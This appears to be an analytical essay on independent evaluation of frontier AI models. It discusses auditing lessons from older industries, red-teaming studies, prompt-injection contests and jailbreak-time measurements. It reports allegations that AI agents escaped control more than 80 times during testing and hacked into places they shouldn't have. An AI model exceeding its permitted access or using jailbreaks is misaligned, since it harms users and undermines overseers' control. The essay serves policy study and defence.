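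Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams, chooses which staff they speak to, and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. There can be ordinary reasons for approving team members. In Transluce's case, OpenAI can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before giving outsiders access. Control over interviews is more troubling, because the assessors may not get to speak to the person with the most to say.

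thezvi makes what is probably the most important criticism. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. The four could all finish good work and still not notice that a team had skipped a required test. The newsletter nevertheless welcomes the agreements as valuable investigations by credible organisations, which nobody had forced on OpenAI.

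OpenAI replies that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and they have a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI also intends to follow Transluce's pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect release decisions.

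The lack of standards doesn't explain much of OpenAI's caution. Anthropic said in September that it had none to follow either, and by mid-October METR had roughly employee-level access there. OpenAI's leak investigation may be a better explanation, but Altman made his promise eleven days after The Information published its story about Astra, so he would already have known that leaks were a risk. The agreements are a large improvement on a three-day test but fall well short of what he promised. Both companies' terms are new and could change quickly, as Anthropic's did within a month.

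### What the rules require, and who can stop a release

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor who finds weak controls can tell the company's board but can't use the accord to stop the company from releasing a model, because the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

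European rules go further. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

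The Code doesn't give those evaluators a veto, but signatories must include any available reports by outside evaluators in what they send to the Commission's AI Office, even if the public sees only a summary. The Commission can act on a critical report by demanding that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing.

American states rely mostly on disclosure. California's law on summaries of risk assessments took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its version as SB 315. A company required to report outside evaluators' involvement could comply by truthfully saying there was none. The reporting duty does not empower evaluators who do take part to delay a release, although a published warning might later help a regulator or a court.

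Two California bills from 2025 take other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. These organisations could refuse or revoke certification, and with it the legal protection, but certification was voluntary, so developers could still release models without it. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have given auditors any say over releases.

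Governments can also act after an incident. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If a company refuses to give a contracted evaluator a document, the evaluator can only publish the refusal, but a lawsuit can compel the company to hand documents over.

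In all these arrangements, someone other than the evaluator has the power to stop a model, whether OpenAI's management and board committee, the European Commission or a court. This is normal in other fields, where an inspector reports and an authority decides. It works only if the authority sees the full findings in time to act. Of OpenAI's four November agreements, only Transluce's has publicly stated terms under which such a body receives the complete findings.

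### AEF-1 and the money

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot in the final report.

This could help because OpenAI's assessors each work under different terms. If all four filled in the same form, readers could see which had chosen their own tests and which had needed permission to publish. Evaluators would also find it easier to turn down bad terms if they could point to minimum terms that their competitors also accept. That only works if companies can't hire an evaluator who ignores the standard, and no government has made AEF-1 compulsory.

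METR has asked developers for more. The day before Anthropic announced its new terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. According to Mother Jones, METR's October proposal for assessing alignment said that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo doesn't meet the request for private interviews, because Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list.

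Pooled funding is meant to remove the other source of dependence. Koivula and Tlaie's common fund would avoid the conflict that Anthropic acknowledges in its deal with Accenture. Experiments on auditors suggest that it matters who pays them. The sums look manageable, since Anthropic already expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in building evaluation capacity through the Accenture deal, about four times the upper end of Koivula and Tlaie's estimate for a large company's contribution.

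Whoever runs such a fund would have great influence, because they would choose the reviewers for every company that paid in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. A fund could reduce that danger by supporting several evaluators with different methods and rotating them between companies. But a new team needs weeks to learn a company's systems, and OpenAI's pilot with Transluce lasts only six weeks.

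## Observational studies of outcomes in AI and in older industries

No published study appears to relate the amount of outside testing an AI model received to the harm it later caused. The available evidence covers earlier steps, such as finding and fixing flaws. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for audits, point to cases in which outsiders found safety and security problems that developers then fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists wider coverage, independence and speed as advantages of evaluators who don't work under contract to the company. Its examples, such as an outside test of LinkedIn's candidate search for racial and gender bias, show that such work is feasible. Fixing a flaw may prevent an incident, but only a comparison of outcomes could show how often it does.

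### What incident counts contain

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the press, and groups reports of the same event. The OECD runs a similar monitor based on automated searches of the news. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

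These totals are a poor measure of how safe the leading models are. The entries range from deepfake scams to crashes of self-driving cars, and only events that attract attention are recorded, so a criminal who quietly gets useful advice from a chatbot is not counted. Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

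California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a much larger figure for a single company. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

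California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

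The number 80 is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, so the public can't tell how many were serious. The number of test runs also matters, since 80 losses of control in a thousand runs would be alarming but 80 in a hundred million might reflect unusually thorough monitoring. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but cases a company chooses to disclose aren't comparable with a total given to a state investigator. And because all 80 incidents happened during testing, they are little evidence of whether outside review protects users of released products.

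### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Suppose a researcher did have incident counts for two companies. Company A makes heavy use of outside testers and company B hardly any.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 20 million |
| Real incidents in a year | 100 | 10 |
| Share that anyone detects | 60% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 2 |
| Recorded incidents per 10 million users | 1.2 | 1.0 |
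| Real incidents per 10 million users | 2 | 5 |

A has 30 times as many recorded incidents as B. Dividing by the number of users removes most of the gap, but A still looks slightly worse, even though B's users are two and a half times as likely to suffer an incident. A detects a larger share of its incidents, perhaps because it has outside reviewers. A good review programme could therefore increase recorded incidents in its first year while reducing actual incidents. Something like this happened to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company and outside researchers looked for similar events and found more.

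Differences in capability can also make outside testing look harmful when it is not. Companies have good reason to send their most dangerous models to the most testers, just as hospitals put their sickest patients in intensive care. Patients there die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they were sicker to begin with. Similarly, a model that can break into hardened software will probably cause more serious incidents than a weak one, however many outsiders have tested it.

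Incidents can also lead to more review. ITPro reported that OpenAI announced its agreements with four embedded assessors after a summer of incidents and in the same week as California's lawsuit. A researcher who compared companies at the end of 2026 would find that OpenAI had a lot of outside review and many known incidents, even if the review was working well. Sometimes the testing itself causes incidents. ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, an outside testing firm.

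All of these biases make outside review look worse than it is, but another can make it look better. A careful company may hire outside testers and also employ excellent safety staff. Its models would then cause less harm than a careless company's even if the outsiders contributed nothing. A raw comparison could therefore understate or overstate the benefit of outside review.

### A more informative comparison

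Comparing releases would be more useful than comparing companies. For each release, researchers would need to know how many hours outsiders spent testing it, which version they tested, and whether they finished before launch. Stelling and colleagues score companies for promising third-party tests of safeguards, but those scores can't provide these details because a company could keep its promise with either five or a hundred hours of testing.

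Researchers also need to measure the outcome the same way for every release. A team that took no part in the earlier testing could attack each model for a fixed number of hours at launch and again three months later. The result wouldn't depend on how many users the model had or how closely the company monitored them.

It would help further to compare different safeguards within the same model. Suppose a company brings in outsiders to test its biology safeguards but leaves its cyber safeguards to its own staff. The time the separate team needs to break the biology safeguards rises from 10 hours on the old model to 30 on the new one, and for the cyber safeguards it rises from 10 hours to 22. The estimated effect of the outsiders is

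(30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8 hours

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To estimate the outsiders' effect, it subtracts the 12 hours of improvement that the company achieved where it had no outside help. It assumes that both kinds of safeguard would have improved equally without the outsiders, which would be false if, for example, the company had also doubled its own biology team.

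The assumption is safest when the amount of outside testing varies for reasons unrelated to risk. An evaluator might fall ill, or might run out of time, as AISI did with some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Outside testing also differed between releases because Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after the launch, but Anthropic may have done so for reasons related to the model's abilities.

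Disasters would be a more relevant outcome than hours of resistance, but they are too rare. If 10% of releases led to a serious incident and outside testing halved that figure, a researcher would need about 430 releases with outside testing and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The industry would take many years to release that many major models, and by then the early ones would have little in common with the late ones.

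### Chemical companies that policed themselves

Other industries have longer records, though each differs from AI in ways that affect the comparison.

| | Agreed standard | Measurable harm | Sanctions | Does the product stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants in Responsible Care | Required practices, but no limits on emissions | Emissions that plants report every year, and accidents | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | Largely, since a plant runs for decades |
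| Factories in supply chains | A buyer's code of conduct and local law | Violations that auditors record | The buyer can take its orders elsewhere | The factory does, but its managers can change conditions after a visit |
| OpenBSD, an operating system | Broad agreement on what counts as a vulnerability | Reported vulnerabilities | None | Mostly, because programmers keep much of the old code |
| AI models | New and mostly voluntary | No consistent count | Fines in the EU, few elsewhere | No, companies replace flagship models within months |

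Responsible Care is the closest parallel to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. American chemical companies set it up in 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

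King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. They preferred emissions to accidents partly because accidents are too rare to be much use in judging a company.

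When Responsible Care began, its members already polluted more for their size and sector than non-members did, so comparing pollution levels would have made this difference look like an effect of the programme. King and Lenox instead compared how quickly companies improved, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year against a standard deviation of about 0.4 in companies' yearly changes, but the programme was meant to speed up improvement.

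They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. Another possibility is that membership protected companies from some of the pressure to improve.

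The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their early emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

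Later estimates are less favourable to the programme. In a sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, plants whose owners took part emitted an estimated 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners didn't. Emissions fell by about 4% a year on average across all the plants, so the estimated effect of membership equals nearly four years of average progress. The estimates correct for companies' choice to join by using, among other things, whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

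### Fewer accidents, more pollution

The evidence on accidents supports the opposite conclusion. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and found that taking part in Responsible Care improved safety. To separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins, they used the pressure that regulators put on firms over pollution. This pressure made firms more likely to join, and they assumed that it didn't otherwise affect accidents. That assumption may not hold, because a manager under pressure from inspectors over leaks may also replace corroded pipes, which would prevent accidents whether or not the company joined.

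If both results are right, the likely explanation is that companies bear more of the harm from accidents than from pollution. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* An explosion destroys the company's own plant, so its managers have a reason to use any good safety advice the programme offers. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. By this logic, an AI company would respond well to an outside tester who finds that its agent deletes customers' files, because it would lose customers if it left the problem unfixed. It would have less to gain from fixing a flaw that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic.

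Responsible Care also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that spillover harm, the damage that one chemical company's accident does to the others, increased after the industry's major crisis and decreased once the companies had set up Responsible Care. It decreased in a period when members were cutting pollution no faster than non-members. This is the nearest thing in the older industries to evidence for the second hypothesis about AI companies. It doesn't prove that the public was fooled, because people may have cared more about explosions than about routine emissions, and explosions may have become less common among members.

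### What happened when outsiders began to certify

By 2002, only 25% of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond what regulators already demanded, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and critics wanted independent oversight. After intense debate among its members, the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made third-party certification compulsory from 2005.

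King thought that this kind of change was needed. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. According to a federal report he cites, his work with Lenox helped to improve Responsible Care. Researchers could test the idea because the change applied to members but not to other companies.

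Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members. They used data on 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on average.

That result weakens the case that outside auditors can make a voluntary programme work, but it doesn't prove that certification had no effect. Serious accidents are rare, so even a study of a thousand facilities could miss a moderate benefit. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right that members had already become safer in the 1990s, certification also had less room to improve safety. And the auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* describes the audits as confirming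 that a company has implemented the programme's requirements. Those requirements have traditionally covered management practices, and a valve can fail even at a company with an excellent procedure for inspecting valves.

AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness when they commit to a process without specifying a result. An auditor could confirm that a company held every meeting its framework requires, and the model could still be unsafe. Nobody yet knows which procedures keep AI agents under control as well as chemical auditors knew, after decades of experience, which ones prevent explosions.

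King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees considered the institute highly successful. It twice passed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The companies therefore faced a real threat of sanctions, although Rees also noted that few companies were involved and that regulation limited competition between them. AI companies compete fiercely, and one that delays a model can lose customers to a rival, so the threat of a sanction matters more for them than it did for the nuclear industry. The European Commission, with its new enforcement powers, could play the role of the nuclear regulator.

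### Auditors in supply chains

Large clothing, electronics and toy brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid overtime. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits to find out why some auditors report more violations than others.

Auditors recorded fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. These characteristics don't change conditions in the factory, so the number of violations in a report depends partly on who wrote it, and a factory can look safer after a change of auditors.

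Brands don't assign auditors to factories at random, so the findings may have other explanations. A supplier that volunteers to pay for an audit may have fewer violations to begin with. A returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones reported last time, which would mean the earlier audit worked. Short and colleagues could control for many differences between factories, but no observational study can control for all of them.

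Payment and familiarity are both concerns in AI. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for a programme that should last five years, long enough for evaluators to get to know the staff they are evaluating. Rotating evaluators would be more disruptive than rotating shoe factory inspectors, because new evaluators would need longer to become effective than an inspector who can spot a locked door on the first morning. Anthropic could reduce the disruption by replacing part of the team each year.

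The result about pay is harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of the brand that pays for the audit and can take its orders elsewhere. A large customer such as a bank could play that role if it commissioned its own tests before signing a contract. Factory auditors also work from a list of violations that most people agree on, while AI evaluators have to decide what to look for. A lenient AI evaluator therefore has many more ways to avoid finding problems.

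### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

Outsiders have been finding vulnerabilities in commercial software for decades, and companies have been fixing them, but this makes a product much safer only if the number of remaining vulnerabilities falls.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, argued that finding them might not be a good idea. Finding a hole prevents an attack only if a criminal would otherwise have found the same one, which is unlikely if a program has thousands of holes. Criminals can also learn where a hole was from the announcement of its repair, and then attack everyone who is slow to install the update. Rescorla looked at how often people found new vulnerabilities in existing software as it aged. If the supply was running down, discoveries should have become less frequent. His data didn't show a clear decline, and he couldn't exclude the possibility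 that the rate stayed constant for years.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*, a study of 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. By the end, 61% of the code dated from before the first version they studied and had not been changed since. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer vulnerabilities in this old code as the years passed.

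The improvement was slow. Vulnerabilities present at the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and they still made up 62% of all those reported during the study. OpenBSD is also an unusually favourable case because its developers are known for auditing their own code, so not all of the improvement can be credited to outsiders. Reports may have become rarer partly because people lost interest in searching old code. Still, the study is good evidence against the strongest version of Rescorla's doubt, because it suggests that the number of remaining flaws does fall in at least one carefully maintained product.

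AI models rarely last long enough for this to happen. The median flaw in OpenBSD went undiscovered for more than two and a half years, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months after GPT-5.5. When a company trains a new model, some old flaws disappear without anyone fixing them, some return, and new ones appear. The filters and monitors around a model are more like OpenBSD's old code, because a company can keep and improve them from one model to the next. Outsiders' work on those filters and monitors should therefore stay useful longer than work on the model's own tendency to refuse.

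Rescorla's worry about slow updates applies fully to models whose weights anyone can download. If outsiders publish a jailbreak for one of these models, the developer can release a safer version, but criminals can keep using the old one. The worry mostly doesn't apply to a model on a company's own servers, because the company can repair it for every user at once, as OpenAI did within a day for ChatGPT Agent.

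## Experiments on auditors, red teams and safeguards

No AI company appears to have published a randomised test of its external red teaming. In such a test, researchers would randomly choose which models or safeguards outsiders attack and which they leave alone. Careful companies and dangerous models would then be about equally common in both groups, so if the groups later differed by more than luck could explain, researchers could credit the outsiders.

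The closest studies have other aims. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three of the largest public red-teaming exercises run by third parties, including a 2024 pilot for the American standards agency NIST and a Singaporean challenge on bias in nine countries and languages. In the pilot, volunteers tried to get as many rule-breaking answers as possible from three models. This produced a list of faults but no comparison with untested models. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China.

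A company could run a randomized trial within a single model by choosing at random which topics' safeguards outsiders test. It might list 40 topics, such as poisons, fraud and self-harm, and assign 20 to outside testers while its own staff test all 40. The main weakness is spillover. If outside testing on one topic leads to a better filter, that filter may also protect the 20 topics outsiders did not test, and the trial would then understate the benefit of outside testing.

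Until someone does this, the best experimental evidence comes from auditors in another industry, simulated red teams and repeated attacks on safeguards.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

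In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

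Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

The old system was largely corrupt. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

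The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the result isn't explained by honest auditors being more likely to volunteer for the new system.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This result is less solid than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of it. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations and is only just statistically significant. Duflo and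 colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution still fell, because the dirtiest plants cleaned up the most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

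The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. The experiment also doesn't prove that changing who pays the auditor is enough. The researchers doubted that a central pool would achieve much if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor.

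The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Its effects might have faded after two years, for instance if the engineers had started colluding with the auditors.

### What AI companies could copy

Each of the four changes has a possible equivalent for AI, though some would be much harder to introduce than others.

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
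|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A fund or regulator draws the evaluator from a list of qualified ones | Few organisations have the skills, and each needs time to learn a company's systems |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Large developers pay into a common fund | Whoever runs the fund gains a lot of influence |
| Backchecks | A second team repeats a random sample of the tests without warning | Two open-ended searches rarely find the same things |
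| Bonus for accuracy | Evaluators earn more if the second team confirms their results | They may report only obvious flaws that anyone could confirm |

Random assignment and pooled pay require agreement between companies, but no new science. The draw wouldn't have to be annual. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest a lot in learning a client's books, and AI evaluators have to make a similar investment.

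Backchecks work best on structured tests. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a second team can send the same requests to the same version of the model. The second team can't easily check a report that an evaluator found nothing serious in three weeks of free exploration, because it would have to repeat the exploration.

The Gujarat auditors could have found the true pollution levels by paying for a laboratory test, but many skipped the test or reported a different result. An AI evaluator can work honestly for a month and still miss a dangerous flaw. Copying the Gujarat reform could therefore make AI evaluators less lenient, but it wouldn't make them better at finding flaws.

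Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. The researchers expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than cleaning up. Under a voluntary arrangement such as the White House accord, a bad report mainly embarrasses an AI company, and only if the public hears of it. The European Commission's power to fine companies and withdraw models is closer to the power that made honest audits matter in Gujarat.

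### How instructions change what red teams find

Two equally skilled red teams might well report different results for the same model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome depends on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they can make and which tools they use. Among the studies they cite is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), whose title states its conclusion. A model that withstands single messages may still give way to a person over a longer conversation.

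Michael Feffer, who led the survey that asked whether red teaming was a silver bullet or security theatre, has since studied how instructions affect red teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. The instructions to attackers ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left it to the tester's judgement.

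They then ran a simulation in which an AI model carried out the attacks and only its instructions varied. They started from five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, AISI and two other organisations had written for human testers. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The broadest instructions might name only "physical harm", and the narrowest might name one particular poison. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version and tried them on five models with downloadable weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model judged which attacks had succeeded.

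| What the instructions contained | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, narrower or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples of harmful behaviour, or none | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| A definition of harm, or none | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail in the instructions. On average, the level of detail changed the success rate by only about two percentage points. The effect was larger for one heavily guarded model, where attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under broad instructions and about 5% under narrower ones. A company could therefore report a lower success rate by asking testers to concentrate on the danger it guards against best. It may have good reason to do so, since that danger is often the worst one. The scoring also counts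 a mildly harmful answer that passes the threshold the same as a recipe for a poison, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean testers found more serious problems.

The results for length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence. Versions of the same original either all had examples or all lacked them, so the comparison is between a few originals and the rest, which also differed in other ways.

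The kind of harm affected attack success almost as much as the choice of model. A typical change of model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, the change of model would raise it to about 21% and the change of harm to about 20%. If a company announces that attacks succeed less often on its new model than on the old one, readers need to know whether the testers had the same instructions both times.

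Feffer and colleagues also found the main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as the target. But no human testers took part, and they might respond differently from a model. An experienced virologist might ignore a badly written brief, while a paid crowdworker might follow it even more literally than a model would.

### People against automated attackers

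Much of the attacking in red teaming is now automated, which raises the question of what human outsiders add. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated methods were good at generating many attacks but tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. It tried to correct this by training an attacker model with more reward for attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

Two years later, OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with people. It took scenarios from a 2025 contest in which human red teamers had tried to trick AI agents with instructions planted in material the agents read, and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the human ones. GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than the people had. OpenAI warns that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general.

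That caution is justified, because GPT-Red could write new attacks, while the human attacks were fixed texts from the contest. If the contestants wrote them for different models, the comparison favoured GPT-Red. GPT-Red also succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against newer ones, which suggests that the newer models resist this kind of attack better. However, the company that measured this makes both GPT-Red and the models it attacked.

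*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives more general reasons to distrust such comparisons. Open contests attract experts as well as beginners who repeatedly submit the same thing, so the average contestant's success rate understates what a skilled attacker can do. Suppose 95 beginners each succeed in 1% of their attempts and five experts each succeed in 50%. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the average success rate is about 3.5%. A machine that succeeds 20% of the time does almost six times as well as the average person but worse than every expert. Attempts also take different amounts of time. A machine that needs thousands of tries to find a weakness may still find it sooner than a person who needs ten.

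Success rates also don't measure variety. A human expert who succeeds five times in five different ways gives the company more to fix than a machine that succeeds 1,000 times with one trick. The best test of what human outsiders add would be to let the machine search first and then count the flaws that only the people found.

### How long it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded how many hours its experts need to find a jailbreak in different models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the search now takes much longer for some models and kinds of harm. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher,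 reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models.

Luck can produce large differences between searches. Suppose each figure came from a single search, and an expert was equally likely to succeed in any given minute. Two equally strong models would then produce a rise of at least 40 times in 1 of 41 comparisons (about 2.4%). So luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more plausible if people quote the most striking of many comparisons.

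AISI's experts took seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, which is only a working day, and other people can then copy it. A criminal might need longer, however, since the company could ban him partway through.

Protection remains very uneven. Davies reports that unlocking biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer, as capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

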